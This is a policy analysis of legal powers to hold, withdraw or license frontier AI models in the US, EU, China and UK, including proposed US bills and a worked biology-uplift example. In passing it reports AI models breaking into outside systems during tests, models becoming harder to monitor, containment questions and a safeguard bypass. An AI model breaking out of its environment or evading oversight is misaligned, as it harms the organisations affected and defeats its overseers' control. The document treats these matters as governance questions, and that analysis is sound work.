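An official who had to stop a model could reasonably follow the same sequence. The administration made a request before issuing an order, and it acted on a warning from a company with the expertise to test the model. After talks began, technical staff from both sides worked on a specific fix, and CAISI tested it. Access returned in stages, starting with organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick then withdrew the order in writing, so that customers and cloud providers knew it no longer applied.

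The letter itself is a poor model. A better one would state:

1. **The finding.** The company needs enough technical detail to reproduce the problem. Officials can keep this confidential until there is a fix, and publish a summary afterwards.
2. **The legal ground, and why it fits.** An order based on Chinese military intelligence should explain why it applies to a user in Canada.
3. **The version and the function.** The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Withdrawing Mythos 5 from vetted partners, who already had a version with fewer safeguards, did nothing to fix it.
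4. **Who keeps access.** The developer's own staff should be able to work on the repair from the first day. Anthropic's foreign employees waited two weeks.
5. **What would end the order.** The developer should know which test it has to pass, who will run it and when officials will next review the decision.

An order should also not depend on facts the company cannot check. Officials who want a model withdrawn from everyone should say so and find a law that allows it. If they want to block only certain foreign users, they have to give the company time to identify those users or accept that the company will probably block everyone.

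Commerce could also have made the standard public for all developers. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category in the export control list, which would let BIS publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Publication would have been slower than a letter, but it could have followed the letter within weeks. It would have shown whether OpenAI and Google faced the same rule.

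Finally, officials should keep other disputes out of the decision. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Two months later, the California judge used officials' statements as evidence that the supply-chain designation was a punishment. Sacks insisted that the export order had nothing to do with that dispute, and he may have been right, but Anthropic's lawyers could have quoted Hegseth's comments to argue otherwise.

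## Powers to restrict models in the EU, China and the UK

The Trump administration had to stretch a law written for exports to stop Fable 5. The EU's AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. China reviews chatbots and similar services before the public can use them, though mainly for the content they produce. No UK statute covers the release of a model, and the government's testers can test models only with developers' consent.

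### The AI Office's powers, from questions to recall

The European Commission uses its powers over general-purpose models through the AI Office. The table is based on the legal texts on the Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* pages. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can ask for |
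|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess compliance, or when the Act's scientific panel makes a substantiated request | The documents the Act requires, and any other necessary information |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the panel | Access to the model, including its source code |
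| Mitigation (Article 93) | When an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level | Measures that reduce the risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Limits on who can get the model, or its removal from the market |

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal compliance talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if talks are not sufficient. A formal request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

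The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the practical details. The Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can demand access to models without safeguards and fine developers that refuse, whereas CAISI gets this access by agreement with developers.

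The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' work. This stops the company from learning the tests and training its next model to pass them. The company also cannot watch what outsiders do with its most valuable files, so the regulation requires the Commission to check an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing them. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert has had with developers in the previous 12 months. If applied strictly, this requirement would exclude many people who know how to test frontier models, since developers are the main customers for such tests.

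Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation, but oddly the text sets no such condition for the more drastic step of withdrawing the model. On a literal reading, the Commission could skip the evaluation in that case. Doing so would be unwise, because a court would ask whether the measure was proportionate, and the Commission would have little evidence to offer.

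A developer can avoid an imposed measure by offering commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. This is the EU's nearest equivalent to the terms Anthropic accepted to get Fable 5 back. The difference is that a formal decision records the EU commitments, and the Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks them.

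The July regulation also contains the closest thing in EU law to a hold. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must also make a prima facie finding, based on evidence that looks sufficient at first sight, that the developer has infringed the Act. A developer that launches a hazardous model with weak safeguards has probably done so by breaching its duty to reduce systemic risks.

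A developer could challenge the legal basis of such an order, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures and the Commission introduced them in a procedural regulation. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described the draft as a "procedural engine" that created no new substantive obligations. The Commission would answer that a power to withdraw models is useless in an emergency if the Commission cannot use it quickly. No court has ruled on this question.

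An EU restriction would be easier to obey than the American order was, because it would depend on where the company offers the model rather than on each user's citizenship. Anthropic could block accounts in the EU and keep serving everyone else. But that would do little to prevent hacking, since someone outside the EU could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

### Hearings, fines and courts

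The Act's recitals, reproduced in Springlex (2024), give developers the procedural rights in *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), part of an earlier EU regulation on product checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The company gets at least 10 working days to be heard beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, apart from a few phone calls.

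Fines have their own procedure. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- ignores a request for information or gives a wrong or misleading answer;
- refuses access for an evaluation;
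- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

The last item is what gives a "request" to withdraw a model its force. The Commission cannot switch the model off itself.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the file. Only named outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted documents, because some may come from competitors. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years.

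The maximum fine is large but may not always be enough to make a company comply. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 15% of it from the EU, the maximum is €600 million, or about ten weeks of its EU revenue. If withdrawing a model would cost the company most of its European sales for longer than that, refusing and paying the fine might look cheaper. But customers could often move to an older model, which lowers the cost of complying, and the Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept refusing.

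The EU's Court of Justice can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. It can also raise or lower fines. A challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, so a company that wants to keep selling in the meantime must ask the court for a temporary suspension.

### What the Commission has done since August

The powers took effect just after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies by 31 July.

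The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler says developers with systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests. According to Nemko Digital, those requests concerned copyright, and only selected developers received a separate set about security.

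On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their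 models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

By late November the Commission had asked the two companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

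By early December, the Commission was publicly known to have used only one of its formal powers over these models, the power to request information. It had announced no evaluation, mitigation measure, withdrawal or fine. Three months is a short time for a new regulator opening its first cases, but a long time compared with the gap between model releases. OpenAI and Anthropic each launched two new flagship models between the first requests and Uuk's report on 24 November.

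The two companies may also have a defence. Article 2(8) of the Act, which Pistillo examines, exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers say the research exemption means the Act doesn't cover testing, Constantin reported. Virkkunen disagrees and says existing law can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

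The defence is weaker for models that have already been released. The Next Web reported that the break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, and a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI put Sol on general release on 9 July, so it is hard to describe all later work on it as research before launch. Even if the tests are exempt, the Commission can argue that they are evidence of how well OpenAI secures the models it sells.

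The Commission is also short of staff. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The two figures cover slightly different work, but the Office would struggle to evaluate every flagship model. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders, asking them to back the full range of powers, up to market removal and fines. The groups also want officials to be able to verify what developers report about compute and test results, which the AI Office now largely takes on trust.

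### What the Code of Practice adds before launch

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks, but gives little detail on how or when. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out these steps. It is voluntary, and most of the relevant developers have signed it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the AI Office how it does so by other means.

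Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory to the Code must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It compares the results with limits set in its own safety framework, and has promised not to go ahead if the risk exceeds them until it has reduced the risk. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or that it could not find anyone qualified. RUSI notes that the Code calls for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining it.

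The signatory then sends the AI Office a model report that describes the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can accept a short interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

This is much more than California or New York requires, but developers do not need approval to launch. The developer sets the limits, judges whether the model is within them and picks the launch date. A company could submit its report and start selling the model the same day, before anyone at the AI Office had read it. An official who then found a serious gap in the report would have to ask questions or seek an evaluation while customers were already using the model. The Commission could issue an interim order before launch, but only if it had spotted an infringement in time. The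 notice of training compute that developers must send gives it a reason to start looking early.

The company's report under the Code still gives officials a written account of the risk, which they can compare with what later goes wrong. The Commission also takes Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

### China's filing system

China reviews services before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must complete a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship. In practice, a company needs a completed filing before it opens a chatbot to the public, although the Measures do not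 use the word "approval".

The company first tests its own service or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to the provincial branch of the CAC, along with information about its training data, lists of blocked keywords, and test accounts for officials to try the service. The provincial branch does its own checks and passes the file to the CAC in Beijing. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed usually completes a simpler registration with the province.

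A technical document from February 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, shows what the tests measure. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main tests worked like this:

| What the tester samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Items of training data, checked by hand | 4,000 | At least 96% acceptable |
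| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. A filter on the service can account for much of the score on the other tests, so a good score is weak evidence of what the underlying model could do without the filter. The 2024 document told developers to keep in mind the risk that models might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks.

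Companies generally allow several months for the process. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after regulators cleared the first group of services. That case was unusual because the rules were still being written for most of the wait. The CAC had completed filings for 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has risen since. The system can evidently handle many filings, which is easier when each review relies on a standard set of questions and the company does much of the testing.

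The Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can use a powerful model internally indefinitely without filing it. Publishing a model's weights does not clearly count as providing a service, though a company that uses them to run a public chatbot in China has to file that chatbot. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so the review may come too late to contain the model.

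Broader legislation may close some of these gaps. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. These standards could cover training and internal use. This is still a plan, however, and the filing rules remain the main control on launches.

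### The UK's reliance on agreement

The UK AI Security Institute can test a model before release, look for ways around its safeguards and tell the developer and ministers what it finds. It needs the developer's agreement to do any of this. When OpenAI and Anthropic looked likely to withhold new models in September, the institute had no legal means of getting them.

No British statute gives ministers a general power to hold or withdraw a model because it is dangerous. They could try to adapt several laws made for other purposes:

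- **Export Control Act 2002.** Ministers can restrict transfers of sensitive technology abroad. The law might cover a British developer's weights, but it would not stop an American company from serving British customers.
- **National Security and Investment Act 2021.** Ministers can block or set conditions on someone's acquisition of a company or of assets such as software. An ordinary subscription to a chatbot is a poor fit.
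- **Online Safety Act 2023.** The regulator Ofcom can ask a court to restrict access to some online services, including some chatbots. The Act is about illegal content and the protection of children, so a model's talent for hacking would not be grounds by itself.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. It then repeatedly postponed the bill, and by December 2026 no act required a developer to submit a model for testing or to delay a launch.

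One reason not to change the institute is that developers are more open with researchers than with a regulator that can fine them, as their reluctance to give the EU AI Office access suggests. A law could let the institute test models and give ministers or another body the power to act on the results. That would protect some of the developers' trust, though they would know that the findings might go to a body with that power.

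### Timing, legal basis and appeal

| | EU | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials act | Mostly after launch; earlier in urgent cases with signs of an infringement | Before a service opens to the public | Before launch, if the developer agrees |
| Legal basis | The AI Act and the July 2026 procedural regulation | The 2023 Interim Measures | Agreements with developers |
| If the developer refuses | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The service cannot lawfully open, and the CAC can have it suspended | The institute does not get the model |
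| Appeal | A hearing, then the EU courts | Administrative review or a court, in principle | No order to appeal against |

China tests models before launch, which is the best timing of the three for preventing harm, but its tests mostly cover harms other than weapons and hacking. The Commission can examine a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking in as much depth as it likes, but will usually do so after launch. The EU could combine China's timing with the Commission's deeper examination by requiring developers to send the full model report some weeks before launch. The AI Office would then have time to ask for an interim order in the rare case that needed one, and other launches could go ahead without its consent.

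The right of appeal also protects developers less than it appears to from the table. A Chinese company that sued the CAC would be suing the agency that reviews its next product. EU courts are independent of the Commission, but a full case commonly takes years, and a flagship model is replaced far sooner. If the Commission has taken a model off the market, an appeal therefore helps the developer mainly if a judge suspends the measure in the first few weeks.

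## Proposed US laws for approving or blocking a release

Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would give the federal government an express power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Officials would no longer have to rely on export law or a company's willingness to wait. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

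### The three main bills

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would allow the government to block dangerous models. The bills differ mainly in what a developer has to do before launching a model.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
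| Form in December 2026 | Senate bill | House bill from July; Trahan's revision from November | Discussion draft |
| Before a release | The developer needs approval | The developer can release unless the government blocks the model | The developer must meet federal safety requirements; the government can block the model |
| Who examines the model or the company | The new regulator's evaluation programme | Private verifiers with a government licence | Government evaluators inside the company |
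| Safety standard | The regulator's conditions for approval | The developer's own framework; no binding federal standards | Federal requirements |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

According to Schiff's press release, as carried by Targeted News Service, MONITOR is for "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing system.

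FRONTIER stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Trahan in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republicans and two Democrats among its sponsors and shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. That version ties coverage to a developer's research spending, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Unlike the states' revenue threshold, this test could cover a laboratory that has no products for sale.

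*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that Trahan's revision made two large changes to the bill. The revised bill sets a minimum that states can exceed, and it adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself.

SAFE is the broadest of the three. An outline from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), included mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft that followed would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start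 18 months after it became law.

The bills also differ in how early they apply to a model. A rule that requires approval only at release does not cover earlier use by staff, when SAFE's resident evaluators could already see the model. FRONTIER's new risk category also concerns activity inside a company, but a private verifier would have to examine internal research to assess it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to go further after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he was pushing to add language on containing models and to hold a committee session on the bill in September.

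### Earlier and competing proposals

FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and required large developers to hire private verifiers. Companies would have faced a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

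The draft's main difficulty was that it would have overridden state rules on how companies develop models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. LawAI concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". FRONTIER's July version narrowed the preemption to three functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, still objected to it.

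Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme that includes classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers that refuse to take part could not deploy their systems, but a bad test result would not by itself block deployment. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent form of oversight. Under the text on congress.wiki, it would also propose options in case superintelligence seems likely, including "potential nationalization".

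In September 2026, supporters of a bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models tried to pass it through the Senate's fast-track procedure. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans blocked it and one other bill. A single senator's objection can block a bill under this procedure, so the outcome doesn't show how many senators opposed the AI Safety Board bill.

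Senate leaders were negotiating their own draft that month. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would have placed AI companies under a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within a week. This was probably the bill that Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, attribute to John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. As of 9 October, Hashim and Irwin thought a deal was still a long way off.

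Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government would have to prove its case in court.

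Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After safety advocates attacked the draft, the company said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

### Approval first, or release unless blocked

Both designs have long histories in other industries. A new medicine needs approval before it goes on sale. Companies that plan a large merger have to notify the government and normally wait 30 days, but officials have to go to court to stop it.

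The main advantage of requiring approval before release is that it gives the developer a reason to produce good evidence. If a test is inconclusive, the developer cannot launch, so it will pay for a better test. If the government instead has to make the case for blocking a model, an inconclusive test helps the developer, which then has little reason to run a larger one. Approval also suits open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

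A power to block lets officials concentrate on a few models. If developers launch 30 flagships a year and two are worrying, a licensing agency has to process all 30, while an agency with only a power to block has to investigate two. But it has to find out which two before they launch. A notice and a short waiting period, as in merger law, would help it do so without making every developer wait for approval.

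Approval also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If the evidence for one application cost $5 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. The Great American AI Act would have excluded companies with less than $50 million in revenue from its definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

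As a licensing law, MONITOR would be a large change from a system in which developers release models without approval, but a smaller change from the informal clearance that OpenAI waited for in the summer of 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's secret framework a de facto licensing system. Under a published statute, developers would at least know whether they need permission and whom to ask.

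### Government testers or private verifiers

An independent verification organisation is a private body that assesses a developer under rules the government sets. Khan treats the choice of assessor as separate from whether the assessor can stop a release, so Congress could combine private verifiers with either design. In the Great American AI Act and FRONTIER, the system would work roughly as follows:

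1. The government licenses several verifiers. In the Great American AI Act this was CAISI's job.
2. A developer above a certain size hires one or more of them.
3. The verifier assesses whether the developer's safety framework, if the company follows it, adequately reduces catastrophic risk.
4. If the verifier finds a serious hazard, the developer has to report it.
5. The government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable.

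The verifier therefore judges a company's procedures more than any single model, and nothing in these five steps requires its consent to a launch.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can also pay more than the government, which matters when the companies they inspect are trying to hire the same people. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports FRONTIER because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, expects competition between verifiers to improve their methods.

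Competition could also make verifiers lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. AI developers would be similarly tempted to choose an easy verifier over a strict one. The threat of losing a licence helps, but Fathom describes revocation as the answer when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field", which may be too late if the model helps someone build a biological weapon.

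NetChoice, an industry trade group, told the Washington Examiner that the audits and data sharing in the Great American AI Act could put trade secrets at risk.

Anthropic's draft also uses private evaluators, with less supervision. They would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft is stricter than the Great American AI Act in one respect, because an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce directly. But the 72-hour deadline would run from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could lawfully wait more than a month to report it.

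The draft calls for periodic evaluations. If these were annual, a developer could launch five or six flagship models between evaluations.

Government evaluators inside the company, as in SAFE, do not depend on the developer for fees or future contracts, and they can use classified information. But a regulator that could not fill its posts would have weaker evidence than a well-paid private firm. Schiff has praised a third arrangement, independent monitors inside the companies. Some developers had already volunteered for it, but Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation could require it of all of them.

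### Binding standards or the developer's own

FRONTIER leaves the details of safety to each developer's framework, which a verifier judges by a single public standard of whether it adequately mitigates catastrophic risk. This goes further than the California and New York laws, which don't require any outsider to find a developer's framework adequate. It also lets methods change without a new rule, which matters when tests go out of date within months.

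The word "adequately" is the weakness, because two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same framework, and each developer would help define the limits that apply to it. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, the coalition also asked for mandatory audits before companies deploy models "both internally and externally".

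Binding standards would treat competitors equally and give officials something definite to enforce, but they would be hard to write. Some dangers have no agreed measure, so a regulator required to issue a rule might choose something easy to count, such as the number of tests a company ran. A workable compromise would be to set the questions every developer must answer and the quality of evidence it must provide, but let developers choose the method. For example, a rule could require a minimum number of volunteers in a biology trial without prescribing which safeguard a company should use.

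### An agency's decision or a court's

If an agency can block a model itself, it can act within days and use staff who understand the tests. The company can sue afterwards, but courts generally ask whether the agency had the authority, considered the evidence and explained its decision, and do not redo the technical assessment. If officials must first persuade a judge, the judge forms an independent view, which protects the company better but takes longer.

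Anthropic's draft has a precedent in consumer law. When a product is "imminently hazardous", the Consumer Product Safety Commission can ask a federal court to order its seizure or recall. The word "imminent" suits a heater that catches fire better than it suits a model, because someone who got a model's help with a biological weapon might need a year to make it. A judge could decide that the risk begins on the day of release, or that an attack a year away is not imminent.

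The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker has to be. In most US civil cases, the party with the burden of proof has to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. Some cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard with no official percentage. The outcome also depends on what that party has to prove. If releasing a model creates a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 100, twice the threshold in Anthropic's draft. Officials would still lose if they had to show that an attack will probably happen, but they might win if they had to show only that a serious risk probably exists.

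Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. In June the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a letter, without having to show a court anything. If Congress let the government block a model only on the grounds in the draft, a judge might well conclude that the government could no longer use export law to do so.

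On the other hand, the legal basis for the June letter was weak, and a court might have struck it down. In an emergency, a narrow power that clearly exists may be more useful than a broad one that a judge could suspend the same week. The draft would need a standard low enough for officials to meet. As written, it protects better against another Fable 5 order than against a dangerous model. Anthropic has an interest in that protection because it is the only developer to have received such an order.

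### One ambiguous model under four proposals

In this invented example, a developer finishes a model in 2029, when whichever law Congress passed is fully in force. The developer recruits 100 people with no training in biology and gives them a written planning exercise that stands in for part of the work of making a biological weapon. Fifty use only the internet, and 15 of them succeed. The other 50 use both the internet and the model, and 22 succeed.

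The model appears to raise the success rate from 30% to 44%, an increase of 14 percentage points. But the trial is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 5 points to an increase of about 33. Officials consider an increase of 10 points or more dangerous. If the trial is the only evidence, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true increase is that large.

Under MONITOR, the developer cannot release the model until the regulator approves it. If the developer has to show that the increase is below 10 points, it fails, because there is only a one-in-three chance of that. The regulator could refuse approval or wait for a larger trial, but larger trials do not always settle the question. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 5 and 23 points, and the chance of a dangerous increase would still be only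 80%.

Under **FRONTIER**, whether the developer can release the model depends first on what it wrote in its framework. If it promised to hold back any model that shows a statistically significant increase, it can launch, because the interval includes zero. A careful verifier should have objected to that promise in advance, since a developer can make a significant result less likely by recruiting fewer people. If the developer promised instead to show that there is no dangerous increase, it can't release the model with 22 successes. The government could also block the model, but it would have to act on a two-in-three estimate.

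Under **SAFE**, government evaluators inside the company would probably have heard about the trial while staff were planning it, and could have pressed for 200 people per group from the start. Whether the model launches depends on how the federal requirements treat inconclusive results. If the requirements don't cover them, officials would have to use the emergency power, and a planning exercise may not show the serious and immediate danger that power requires. The liability provision may not help either, because it covers a model's unintended actions, and a terrorist who asks for help is using the model deliberately.

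Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has to decide whether there is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The trial shows that the model may help beginners with a plan, but not that anyone intends to carry out such a plan or could do so. The evaluator probably does not report the result, and the developer releases the model. If the evaluator did report it, Commerce would still have to convince a judge.

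The next table adds a second case, in which 33 of the 50 people with the model succeed. The increase is then 36 points, and even the bottom of the interval, 18 points, is above the danger line.

| | 22 of 50 succeed | 33 of 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | No release without better evidence or a safer version | Refusal |
| FRONTIER | Depends on the developer's framework | The framework should stop the release; if not, the government can |
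| SAFE | Depends on the federal requirements | The requirements or the emergency power probably stop the release |
| Anthropic's draft | Release | The evaluator may report it; a court decides |

The proposals therefore differ most when the evidence is uncertain, which is common for these tests. In that situation, MONITOR could keep a harmless model off the market for months, while Anthropic's draft would allow a dangerous one to be released. Officials may be able to restrict a dangerous model after release if it stays on the developer's servers, but not if the developer publishes the weights. This is a reason to ask for stronger evidence of safety before an open-weight release.

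### Favouritism and the safeguards against it

A serious objection to all of these bills is that officials could use the power to refuse a release to favour or punish particular companies. The events of 2026 make this a practical concern. A federal judge found that one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic was retaliation. Officials chose which companies could use GPT-5.6 first and did not publish their reasons. MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary, a political appointee, signed the order against Fable 5.

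Officials could punish a company more easily if every release needed their approval than if they only had the power to block a release. A licensing agency can hold up a release by never finishing its review, whereas an agency that wants to block one has to issue an order and defend it.

Supporters of these bills point to several protections against biased officials. SAFE's sponsors promise "due process" along with oversight, which would normally include notice, reasons and a chance to reply. FRONTIER has private verifiers do the first assessment instead of a political appointee, though the government could still pressure a verifier by threatening its licence. Anthropic's draft relies on a judge, which is the strongest of these protections, but it also sets a standard of proof that officials would struggle to meet even when acting in good faith.

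Congress could protect developers without making dangerous models so hard to stop. The most useful measures would be:

- published criteria, so that a developer can see whether officials treated a competitor's similar model in the same way;
- written findings from technical staff, which the deciding official has to include in the record and answer if they disagree;
- a deadline for each decision, and a judge who can hear an appeal within days;
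- a rule that keeps officials who buy AI for the government out of decisions about releases.

Secrecy limits the first two, but officials could give the full findings to the company and a judge, and publish only which criterion the model failed.

Another possibility is an independent board of several members from both parties, serving fixed terms. It would be harder to pressure than one secretary, but it would be slower, and a president who can dismiss its members can still control it.

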